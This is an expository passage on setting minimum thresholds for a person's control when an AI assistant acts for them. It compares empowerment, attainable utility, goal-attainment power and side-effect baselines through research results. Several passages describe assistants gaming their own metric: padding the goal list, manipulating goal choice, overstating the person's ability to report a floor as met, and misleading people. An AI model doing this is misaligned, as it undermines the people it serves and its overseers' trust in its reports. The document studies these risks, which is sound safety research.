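Take four options a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, {a} ranks equal to {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ranks equal to {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} ranks equal to {c, d}, whatever the options are. Repeating the step gives the same result for larger sets of equal size, and the second axiom ranks a larger set above a smaller one. A designer who accepts all three axioms must therefore rank sets by size alone, and so must accept the cupboard in exchange for the front door.

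Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend this. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result and blamed the third axiom. In their transport example, the first axiom makes having only a train equal to having only a blue car. If a red car is added to both, the third axiom makes "train or red car" equal to "blue car or red car", although the first pair plainly offers more choice.

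### Giving credit for difference

One reply is to measure the range of the options. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) treats options as points in space and looks at the region they enclose. On this measure, once she can reach the corners of the kitchen, extra positions inside it add nothing. But van Hees objects that someone allowed to voice only the two most extreme opinions would have as much freedom of speech as someone who could also voice everything in between. Similarly, if each storey of the house has two rows of four rooms, an assistant could lock every room except the corner ones without reducing the range.

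Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 2000 with a method that Ryan (2012) describes in the survey *Freedom of Opportunity*. Someone specifies which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the options into as few groups as possible so that every pair within a group is similar. The score is the number of groups. If all positions in the kitchen are similar, they form one group, and the count returns to 64. This is the most direct remedy for the granularity problem, but the similarity limit is another free choice. A hundred positions in a line, 10 centimetres apart, form 10 groups if positions up to a metre apart count as similar, and 17 if the limit is half a metre.

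Options here are also either similar or not, with no degrees in between. Van Hees notes that a blue train and a red bus would therefore offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. He tried to fix this by using degrees of difference. In his version of the third axiom, if two sets offer equal choice, adding the same new option to both adds more choice to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more choice, it still does after the addition, provided that the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

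This leads to a contradiction even with four rooms, evenly spaced along a corridor, if distance means distance to the nearest room in the set. Having only room 1 ranks equally with having only room 4. Room 3 is further from room 1 than from room 4, so adding it to each set makes {1, 3} better than {3, 4}. Room 2 is next to a room in each of these sets, so adding it to both leaves {1, 2, 3} better than {2, 3, 4}. But adding room 2 first and room 3 second gives the opposite ranking by the same reasoning. Van Hees found a similar contradiction using the distance to the furthest room. A score that gives credit for difference may still be useful, but a designer shouldn't expect it to satisfy every rule that sounds reasonable.

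### Giving credit for value

Other economists, following Amartya Sen, argued that a measure of freedom should also consider preferences. Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* (2010) counts only essential options, those whose removal would reduce the person's freedom. One way to identify them is to collect the preferences a reasonable person might have and keep each option that ranks best under at least one of them. The cupboard would then count only if some reasonable person might want it more than any other option. If every option is essential, this method is the same as counting all the options.

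A minimum number of essential options can prevent an assistant from giving a person another option. In one of Puppe and Xu's examples, three options y, z and w are all essential until a fourth, x, becomes available and makes them inessential. The number of essential options falls from three to one even though the person has gained an option and lost none, so an assistant with a floor of three would have to withhold x.

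Puppe and Xu avoid this by comparing two sets at a time and counting how many options from each are essential in the combined set. But such comparisons can form a cycle. With two further options u and v, the set {y, z, w} ranks above {u, v}, which ranks above {x}, which ranks above {y, z, w}. This ranking can't be used to set a threshold, because a threshold needs a scale with a top and a bottom.

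A list of named goals is a blunter way to account for value, and it suits a minimum level better. Klassen and colleagues give a planning program a list of goals that other agents might want to achieve later, with a weight for each. The program then looks for a plan that minimizes the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach. In one test, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

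| How the truck plans | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the factory, ignore side effects | 17 | 3 |
| Change as few facts as possible | 13 | 3 |
| Block as few listed goals as possible | Not reported | 1 |

Changing less of the world didn't help the animals at all. In the other 11 problems tested, the plans based on a list blocked no listed goal. The list is also robust to changes in how a problem is described. Adding one or two copies of every object in a storage problem didn't change the number of blocked goals, though it increased the computing time.

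A floor should set a separate condition for each goal, since a weighted total lets several small goals outweigh a vital one. The wheelchair user's list might include the front door, the bathroom, the kitchen and her bed. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting listed goals could disrupt others that nobody thought to list. They also distinguish between keeping a goal achievable and keeping the person's usual plan workable. In the best plan for the truck, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by its usual route. Someone who can't easily learn a new route may need the usual plan protected too.

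### Stand-ins used in assistance research

Early experiments with assistants mostly used substitutes for reachability that took little compute. Before their lander study, Du and colleagues compared two of these substitutes on a grid where an assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. One version counted the distinct final states in 1,000 random continuations and took the logarithm of the count. The other used the variance of the final states, as in the lander study. Two more versions estimated the person's goal. Each version ran in 100 trials.

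| Assistant's method | Trapped in a corner: success, mean steps | Trapped in the centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Count of distinct final states | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Variance of final states | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infer the goal, any square possible | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |

Variance worked nearly as often as counting but took the person 40% to 68% more steps. It would be a poor basis for a floor, for the same reason as range. If someone is equally likely to end up at any of 11 points spaced a metre apart along a corridor, the variance is 10. Closing off every point except the two ends raises the variance to 25.

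*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes three other measures for a helper that assists a "leader" whose goals it doesn't know. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, and immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. A helper can estimate all three from observation, without a simulator.

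All three depend on how the leader behaves, so a fixed routine lowers them, as it lowers effective empowerment. Entropic choice also includes randomness that the leader didn't cause, so a faulty door that opens and shuts at random can raise it by a whole bit without giving the leader any more control.

In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the helper could hold a door open for the leader. It did so when its horizon was long enough, but not when the horizon was short and discounting was heavy. In another grid, the leader's goal lay in a dead end. With a short horizon and little discounting, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer choices inside. The researchers suggest a constraint as one possible remedy. As with the lander, a floor would work only if the threshold were low enough. Here, it could be no higher than the number of states the leader can reach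 from inside the dead end.

They also retested the variance method of Du and colleagues on these two grids, at every horizon from 1 to 12. With this method, the assistant opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and stayed out of the way only at horizons 1 and 2. Only horizon 2 passed both tests, whereas the original code used a horizon of 10.

In larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice. When a leader needed a partner to gather apples, its immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner, and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a partner acting at random, these figures were 19% and 4%. Choice and reward were therefore both higher with the cooperative partner, but this compares only two kinds of partner.

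In a test without any movement, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers whose tastes it didn't know. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper handed out resources at random, and 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice. A helper trained on their actual tastes did about as well, at 8%. These results support increasing choice when goals are unknown, but none of the experiments tested a minimum level of choice.

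## What a threshold in attainable utility allows and forbids

The planner that Klassen and colleagues tested treats each listed goal as either achievable or blocked, but many goals can be achieved to different degrees. The wheelchair user may want to reach the garden quickly, or to spend as much of the afternoon there as she can. An assistant that keeps her waiting at the door sets back both goals without blocking either. Attainable utility measures how well a person could do at each goal, so it can reflect such losses.

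### The best result for each goal

A reward function describes a goal by giving points to each state. The attainable utility of that goal is the largest total the person could expect to collect, starting from the present state:

V_r(s) = max over π of E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …]

Here r is the reward function, s₀ is the present state s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the later states. As before, π is a policy and γ makes later steps count for less. Suppose she gets one point for each minute in the garden and γ is 0.9. If she is there and can stay, her attainable utility is 10. If she is two minutes away, it is 8.1, or 2.8 if the assistant will also make her wait ten minutes at the door. When the only reward is one point for first reaching a particular state, attainable utility equals reachability, so Krakovna and colleagues treat attainable utility as a generalisation of their own measure.

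*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used attainable utility to limit side effects by penalising an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of extra goals. A floor on a person's control must use the person's attainable utility instead. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent partly for what others can expect to achieve after it has finished. The designer lists possible goals, gives each a probability, and chooses how to summarise their values. Suppose the kitchen and the garden are equally likely goals, each with a value of 0.8, and the assistant changes these values to 1.0 and 0.6. The average stays at 0.8, but the lowest value falls to 0.6.

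| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average that ignores gains above the starting level | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Lowest value | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A floor of 0.8 on the plain average permits the swap. The same floor on the second summary, the lowest value, forbids any loss on either goal, because a gain on the other goal cannot make up for it. Reducing that floor to 0.7 would allow some losses. The lowest value is the starting point for floors that protect each goal separately.

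### Points have no natural size

Averaging scores across goals makes sense only if a point means the same for every goal. Suppose the kitchen is worth 10 points to the wheelchair user if she can get there and 0 if she can't. The threshold is half of her present average, and the assistant locks the only door to the garden. The table shows the result under four ways of scoring the garden.

| Garden's points (blocked, open) | Average before | Threshold | Average after | Floor |
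|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Just met |
| 0, 100 | 55 | 27.5 | 5 | Broken |
| 0, 1 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 5 | Met |
| 100, 110 | 60 | 30 | 55 | Met |

All four describe the same goal because the best way to pursue it is the same in each. Turner and colleagues note that the size of these values can therefore be arbitrary, so they divide their penalty by the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing. This cancels a factor that scales the values for every goal, but not one that scales only the values for the garden. In their experiments every goal gave between 0 and 1 point per state, so the problem hardly arose.

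A designer could score each goal from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Missing the bathroom would then count as no worse than missing a television programme, so this scoring is still a judgement about what matters.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing states one goal at a time. One state gives a person at least as much power as another only if she could do at least as well from it at every possible goal. Rescaling can't change this ordering, but it leaves many pairs of states unranked, such as being wealthy but housebound and being poor but able to move about. The ordering is enough to show that an assistant that only removes options never increases her power. It can't show how much power she has lost, and any threshold below her present level requires that measurement.

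Oberman also objects that averages of attainable utility mix control with luck. If the heating always keeps the house at 21 degrees and she likes 21 degrees, her attainable utility for warmth stays at its maximum even after the assistant takes the thermostat away.

### Goals as probabilities

Heitzig and Potham replace points with probabilities. In their goal-attainment power, a goal is a condition that either comes about or doesn't, and C(s, g) is the person's capability of attaining goal g from state s:

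- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal is already met in s.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the episode has ended without it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The probabilities of the next states come from a model of how she would act if she had that goal, and of how the assistant and other people would act. To find C, we work backwards from the end. Suppose the chair takes one minute to reach the front door, where a spoken command then opens the door nine times in ten, and she gets only one attempt. With γ = 0.99 per minute, her capability at the door is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. A minute earlier, it is 0.99 × 0.891 = 0.882.

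C is a discounted probability and always lies between 0 and 1, so there are no points to rescale. It also reflects her expected behaviour, whereas attainable utility assumes the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham then combine the goals into one score in bits:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliable goals count relative to unreliable ones. Most of the formula follows from requirements stated as axioms.

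| Requirement | What it gives the formula | What it means for a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | Equal treatment of goals | The bathroom counts no more than the attic |
| Goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect which state ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing | A sum over goals | Padding the list with impossible goals has no effect |
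| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | A function that curves upwards | Reliability counts for more than variety |
| Delaying everything equally never changes which state ranks higher | A power of C, with ζ above 1 | Each minute of general delay costs a fixed number of bits |
| The scores of two independent sets of choices add up | The logarithm | One bit is a factor of two |

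The axioms for C leave more freedom, since they allow a family of recursions. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons.

The reliability requirement is attractive because it favors certain results over chance ones. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain results scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results at a probability of 1/2 each, scores 0. But the requirement also lets an assistant raise the score by neglecting whatever the person finds hardest. If she can attain one goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, she scores 0.08 bits. If the first probability rises to 1.0 and the second falls to 0.4, her score rises to 0.21 bits. A floor on this score would therefore permit the change even if she most needs help with the second goal.

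The proposed reason for setting ζ = 2 is symmetry. If each of k results has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2, this becomes −log₂ k, the negative of the score for full control, log₂ k. The symmetry makes the scale neat, but it isn't evidence about how people value reliability.

The formula also addresses part of Oberman's objection about luck. Suppose someone has no thermostat and the house is always at 21 degrees. If the goals on the list are "21 degrees" and "18 degrees", only the first is attainable and the score is 0 bits. That score is correct, and the formula produces it because the list includes "18 degrees".

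### One threshold, two kinds of loss

Suppose the wheelchair user has four goals, each attainable with probability 0.9 after any discount. With ζ = 2, her score is log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 bits. The designer sets the threshold at 1.28 bits, and each of the three changes in the table lowers her score to about that level.

| Change | Sum of C² | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| She loses one goal outright and keeps three at 0.9 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
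| All four goals fall to about 0.78 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Two become certain and two fall to about 0.46 | 2.42 | 1.28 |

The two changes would be very different to live with. In the first case she may never get to the bathroom unaided. In the second she can still do everything, but failures are more than twice as common. The score treats the changes as equal, so a minimum score lets the assistant make whichever change better serves its other objective.

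The floor guarantees that at least three of the four goals remain possible, because two certain goals give only 1 bit. It also guarantees that the most attainable goal has a probability of at least about 0.78, because four goals below that can't add up to enough to meet the floor. It doesn't guarantee that any particular goal remains possible.

A larger ζ makes the floor stricter about general unreliability. With ζ = 1, losing one of the four goals lowers the measure as much as letting all of them fall to 0.68. With ζ = 4, a fall to only 0.84 has the same effect. A designer who worries more about all the goals becoming less reliable than about losing one of them should choose a larger exponent.

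The same trade exists in the full house, where a threshold of 5 bits permits locking the front door for the night. It also permits an assistant that does not lock the door but makes each of the 64 goals succeed only 71% of the time. If γ is 0.99 per minute, delaying every goal by a minute lowers the measure by 0.029 bits, so the assistant could instead make her wait half an hour for everything.

### When more options lower the score

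The count of reachable states never falls when someone gains an option. Goal-attainment power can, because a longer menu gives more chances to choose wrongly. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses among k options, each of which leads to a different goal. Her probability of picking the one she wants is

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and a very large β means she almost never errs. The score is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. The table shows the effect of the menu's length when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

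| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal-attainment power | Power if she never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits | 3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 64 | 24% | 1.90 bits | 6 bits |

Only menus of 7 to 56 options meet a floor of 2 bits, so an assistant that offers all 64 would have to hide some of them. This is sensible if the menu is a screen of small buttons and her hand shakes. But if the designer has underestimated her, the assistant would have to take away choices she could have used. Oberman's ordering would never rate the longer menu lower, because it compares the best she could do with each menu and ignores mistakes.

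Maximising the score with ζ = 2 also has an odd result, since the highest-scoring menu is always so long that she gets what she wants only about half the time. A floor doesn't push the assistant towards that length, although a menu of 19 options scores well above the floor.

A floor can also require the assistant to check before it acts, because people make mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders one of two things and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If γ is 0.99 and the assistant obeys at once, each goal has a capability of 0.89, which gives a score of 0.67 bits. If the assistant asks her to confirm, and starts again when her two answers differ, the capability rises to 0.96 and the score to 0.89 bits. A second confirmation lowers the score slightly because of the extra delay. A floor of 0.8 bits would therefore forbid immediate obedience, although that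 sounds like the most respectful behaviour.

### Moving a threshold from one measure to another

Empowerment and goal-attainment power both come in bits, so copying a threshold between them is tempting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a relation between the two by way of a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the information, in bits, that an observer gains about which goal the person was pursuing by watching what happens. If four goals are equally likely and each leads to its own visible result, goal revelation is 2 bits. Their theorem puts the quantities in order:

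B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

B is a lower limit that depends only on goal-attainment power I and the number of goals N. For I between 0 and log₂ N, it is

B = (2^I / N) × I + (1 − 2^I / N) × log₂((N − 2^I) / (N − 1))

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess the person's goal by checking which goal was met. If she usually attains her goal, the guess is usually right, and by Fano's inequality a limit on the rate of wrong guesses implies a minimum amount of information about the goal in what happens. The second holds because her goal affects the world only through her actions. What happens therefore can't reveal more about the goal than her actions convey, and empowerment is the most information that any actions could convey. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no course of events satisfies two of them and that none is met at the start. It uses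 the version of empowerment defined over the whole history of states.

For the four goals at 0.9, a score of 1.70 bits gives B = 1.00, so a floor at that level guarantees at least 1 bit of empowerment. A floor of 1.28 bits guarantees only 0.41 bits. With 64 goals, 5 bits of goal-attainment power guarantees only 2 bits of empowerment, although the actual empowerment may be much higher.

Conversely, a threshold in empowerment, however high, guarantees nothing about what the person can attain, as the board of useless switches showed.

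High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that the person can get what she wants either. In an example with two goals, an interface delivers what the person wants 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the wiring learns just as much. But the person now never gets what she wants, so both capabilities fall to zero and goal-attainment power falls without limit.

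Goal-attainment power therefore detects the fault that empowerment missed in the house with reversed switches. The calculation assumes that she keeps using the controls as before. If the model of her behaviour predicts that she will learn the new wiring, her calculated capabilities recover, and a floor may permit the rewiring.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in less contrived cases using their 50,000 random states, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. Every outcome counted as a goal, and ζ was 1. The ordering held in every state. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and B averaged 0.274 bits. Goal-attainment power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment of 0.585 bits, so a threshold of 1 bit that suits goal-attainment power would be far too strict for empowerment.

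They also compared how the measures rank the 50 states of an environment, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. B rises with goal-attainment power, so both rank these states in the same order.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
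| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | Not reported |

Random guessing would pick the same best state 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But a correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and goal-attainment power rank about one pair of states in five in opposite orders. This is a problem for any conversion formula, because changing the threshold cannot reverse a ranking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the test also favoured agreement, since it had no useless options or scrambled controls. Agreement fell further when they increased the numbers of actions and outcomes.

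A designer who changes measures should therefore set the new threshold from example situations instead of converting the old number. The designer lists situations that the floor should accept or reject, scores each with the new measure, and looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. If there is none, the new measure scores some situation that should be rejected at least as high as one that should be accepted, and the designer needs a different measure or a second floor.

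### Who writes the list, and who models the person

Goal-attainment power depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose the list has 21 goals: watching each of 20 films, and leaving the house. If the wheelchair user can attain them all, she has 4.39 bits. If the assistant locks her in, she still has 4.32 bits, a loss that almost any threshold would permit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can include many more variants of some goals than of others, and that such distortions also make manipulation possible.

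One of several replies is to derive the list of goals from what large language models already encode about human goals in general, so that the assistant needs no data about what this particular person wants. That should reduce the harm from misjudging her, but someone still has to decide how to count goals, such as whether 20 films count as 20 goals or one.

Another reply is to drop the separate list and make every state in the model a goal. This removes one free choice but brings back the problem of describing a room too finely. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, rejects single-state goals partly because they behave badly when the model becomes more detailed.

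The third approach is to learn which goals she is likely to have and weight them accordingly. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between an assistant that ignores her actual goals and one that serves only those. A floor based on these weights would mainly protect what the assistant estimates she wants, so an option she has never used would carry little weight when she first needs it.

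Some evidence suggests that a rough list can work. Turner and colleagues gave their agent goals that assigned random points to each state, and with as few as five of them it still avoided side effects that none of the goals described. They conclude that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, much as a broken lift hinders nearly everything the wheelchair user might do upstairs. But the experiments used small grid worlds, and the agent protected its own abilities. Even in a real home, such overlap would do little to protect a goal that depends on something few other goals require, such as the key to a medicine cabinet.

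In an earlier experiment by Heitzig and Potham, reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a simulated robot had to help a person behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. The list of goals included every open square, and therefore the one the person wanted, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the list omits something important.

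Whoever controls the list of goals can also make a floor easier to meet. Adding impossible goals doesn't change the score, but each easy goal raises it. An assistant that updates its own list could add films until it can meet the floor without opening the front door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of score can manipulate the choice of goals, and they leave the remedy to a companion paper. Anyone setting a threshold should at least fix the list at the same time, and recalculate the threshold whenever the list changes.

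The score depends just as much on the model of the person. In the menu with 64 options, raising β from 3 to 4 increases the score from 1.90 to 3.79 bits, although neither she nor the menu has changed. An assistant that overestimates her could therefore report that it meets a floor of 3 bits while she struggles to get anything done. Heitzig and Potham call this risk "wishful thinking". They ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including the model of human behaviour and the choice of goals.

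A floor also allows the robot to deceive people as long as the score stays above the threshold. Heitzig and Potham note that their robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if the truth would make them coordinate less well. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's model predicts.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem's guarantees apply to the modelled person and hold for the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They propose refining the model from her interactions with the assistant and bounding its remaining error. A designer with such a bound could calculate the score at the least favourable value of β within it and require that score to meet the threshold.

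## A fixed fraction of the person's current level

A designer who doesn't know how much control is enough can still require that the person keep most of what she has. The rule is

τ = κ · M(s_ref)

where M is measured control, as before, s_ref is the reference state, and κ (kappa) is the fraction she must keep. This takes no data about other people. It does take a date, because her "current" level moves whenever the assistant, or anything else, changes her surroundings. It also takes a unit, since 90% of the wheelchair user's 6 bits is only about 42 of her 64 situations. The fractions below apply to situations unless another unit is given.

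### Anchoring and resetting

Suppose κ is 0.9 and the designer measures the reference level once, on the assistant's first day. The threshold is 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, so the assistant must always leave the wheelchair user at least 58 situations. This floor is anchored, meaning later losses don't lower it.

Suppose instead that the designer resets the threshold at a monthly review to 90% of the person's current level. Before the first review, the assistant may reduce her level to 58. The threshold then becomes 52.2, so the assistant may reduce her level to 53, and after the next five reviews it may reduce it to 48, 44, 40, 36 and 33. After the seventh, she may have only 30, less than half of what she started with, even though the assistant followed the rule every month.

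An anchored floor has the opposite weakness. It ignores improvements, so when the new ramp raises her count from 64 to 68, the threshold stays at 57.6. The designer could let the threshold rise but never fall by setting it at 90% of her highest count so far, which gives 61.2. But this makes large temporary improvements hard to undo. If the assistant tries a change that raises her count above 71, the new threshold is higher than 64, and the assistant is not allowed to restore the old arrangement even if she dislikes the new one.

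Heitzig and Potham describe a test whose baseline resets at every step. An action is permissible if people's expected long-term power afterwards is at least what it would be if they kept today's power forever. The test allows a loss now in exchange for gains later. But the next test starts from the reduced level, so if the assistant's plans change, the rule no longer requires those gains.

### Three baseline states

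The reference state can also be hypothetical. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 work on side effects, compared three baseline states:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **The inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **The stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

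They reduced the agent's reward when the current state differed from the baseline, and tested each baseline in small grid worlds.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the route that knocks the dish off the belt is as fast as the one that leaves it alone. Agents penalised for lost reachability knocked the dish off when the baseline was the starting state. Once the person eats the dish, no state that contains it can be reached, so the agent is penalised for a loss the person caused. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. It disappeared with the other two baselines, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway.

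In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back to be broken, which is called offsetting. In the comparison world, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an agent that saves it keeps being penalized for the difference until it puts the vase back.

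| Baseline state | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference | Desired behaviour |
| Agent never acted | Desired behaviour | Offsetting in most versions |
| Agent skipped its last action | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |

The results in the table are for relative reachability, the average loss of access to states. With the inaction baseline, a version that counted only losses and ignored delays avoided offsetting. It gave no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, so the agent had no penalty to reduce by putting the vase back.

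The stepwise baseline performed best, but two years later *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended against it. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the comparison world runs from the beginning, the door was never opened and the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

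Closing the door is also offsetting, but a welcome kind. To prevent the unwelcome kind, they suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for removing it from the belt.

In a test of the longer comparison in the Sushi world, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable interfered with the dish in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

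### From penalties to floors

These experiments tested penalties on an agent's own abilities, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a minimum for a person's control.

Like a penalty, a floor can give the assistant a reason to interfere with other people's actions. Suppose the wheelchair user hires builders who close the upper storey for a month, leaving her 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 situations. If the floor were based on her starting level and covered losses from every cause, the assistant would have to obstruct the builders. With the inaction baseline, the builders also come in the comparison world, so the reference level drops to 32 and the threshold to 28.8. A floor restricts the assistant less than a penalty at first, because the assistant can ignore losses until the threshold is near. After that it restricts the assistant more, because no other benefit can outweigh it.

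Offsetting, where the assistant undoes its own good work to match the comparison world, is only partly a problem with a floor. A floor doesn't reward the assistant for matching that world, so the assistant has no reason to undo its work, but the floor may still permit it. Suppose the lift was broken when the assistant arrived and the assistant had it repaired. In the world where the assistant never acted, she would still have only 16 situations, so the threshold is 14.4 and the assistant could stop the lift again without breaking the rule. To protect the repair, the designer has to restart the comparison from the day the lift was fixed and ask what she would have if the assistant had done nothing since then.

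The stepwise baseline's success with penalties does not carry over to floors. Penalties add up, so an agent that causes ten small losses is penalized for all ten. A floor only limits the loss at each step, regardless of earlier losses. With κ = 0.9 and one-minute steps, the stepwise baseline resets the floor every minute and allows a further 10% loss each time, so the wheelchair user could lose more than half her situations in eight minutes. Setting κ to 1 stops this drift, but delayed losses like the one in the door example can still go undetected.

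For most purposes, the inaction baseline therefore suits a floor best, provided that the designer restarts it after lasting improvements. One practical difficulty is that doing nothing isn't always neutral. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. When the assistant is steering the chair down a ramp, doing nothing may likewise get her hurt, and a reference level based on that outcome would be so low that it would permit almost anything.

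The other difficulty is that the level in the comparison world can depend on chance. If the builders have a 10% chance of coming, the average level in that world is 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 32 = 60.8, which gives a threshold of 54.7. That threshold is too strict if they come and slightly too lax if they don't. Krakovna and colleagues would compare the agent with a world in which the same chance events occur, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

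### Counting only losses

The average that ignores gains, one of the summaries proposed by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, uses the starting state as its baseline. For each value function V, which gives the value of every state for some possible goal or person, the average includes the term

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the state in which the agent finishes.

In an example of this effect, several agents each want to play with a doll that the first agent must leave somewhere. If the first agent is rewarded for the average value, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. If it is rewarded for the lowest value, it minimises the doll's distance from whoever is furthest away. With the one-sided comparison, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

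Even so, they warn that the best plan may still cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. The minimum prevents a gain in one value function from offsetting a loss in another, but each value function is a total, so gains and losses within it can still cancel. Suppose V measures how quickly the wheelchair user can get to the garden. If the assistant blocks the back door, which adds four minutes to her trip, and speeds up the lift, which saves her four, V returns to its starting level. The blocked door then doesn't count as a loss unless another value function depends on it. Their method also allows one V to combine several people's values, so one person's gain can hide another's loss.

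A fractional floor on an average can also leave individual goals unprotected. Suppose the person has ten equally likely goals of equal value, and the floor requires the average of the minimums to stay at or above 90% of its starting level. The assistant may then destroy one goal if it leaves the other nine alone. The designer can prevent this by requiring V(s′) ≥ 0.9 × V(s₀) for each goal. That condition makes sense only if a value of zero means that she gets nothing from the goal, because a percentage depends on where the scale's zero is.

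### When no action can keep the floor

In Heitzig and Potham's version of an anchored floor, long-term power must not fall below its starting value. Their measure, L, combines the power of everyone affected over all future steps. For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, it is

L = −log₂ E[2^(−I₀) + γ · 2^(−I₁) + γ² · 2^(−I₂) + …]

where I₀ is her goal-attainment power now, I₁ is her power one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.99, someone who keeps 6 bits forever has L = −0.64.

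When the person's current level is negative, a floor set at a fixed fraction of it is higher than the level itself. If L starts at −0.64, a 90% floor is −0.58, so she would be below the floor on the first day without having lost anything. For this measure the designer should subtract a margin instead. Requiring L to stay within 0.15 bits of its starting value permits a permanent loss of about 10% of her situations.

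Heitzig and Potham warn that there may be no action that satisfies such a constraint. Suppose each step is a day and the wheelchair user gets flu, spends a week in bed with 2 bits, and then recovers fully. On the first day of the illness, L drops by about 1 bit, as much as if she had permanently lost half her situations, because the formula gives heavy weight to days with little power. If the assistant can't cure flu, no action meets the floor, so the rule as written forbids all of them, including helpful ones such as bringing her water.

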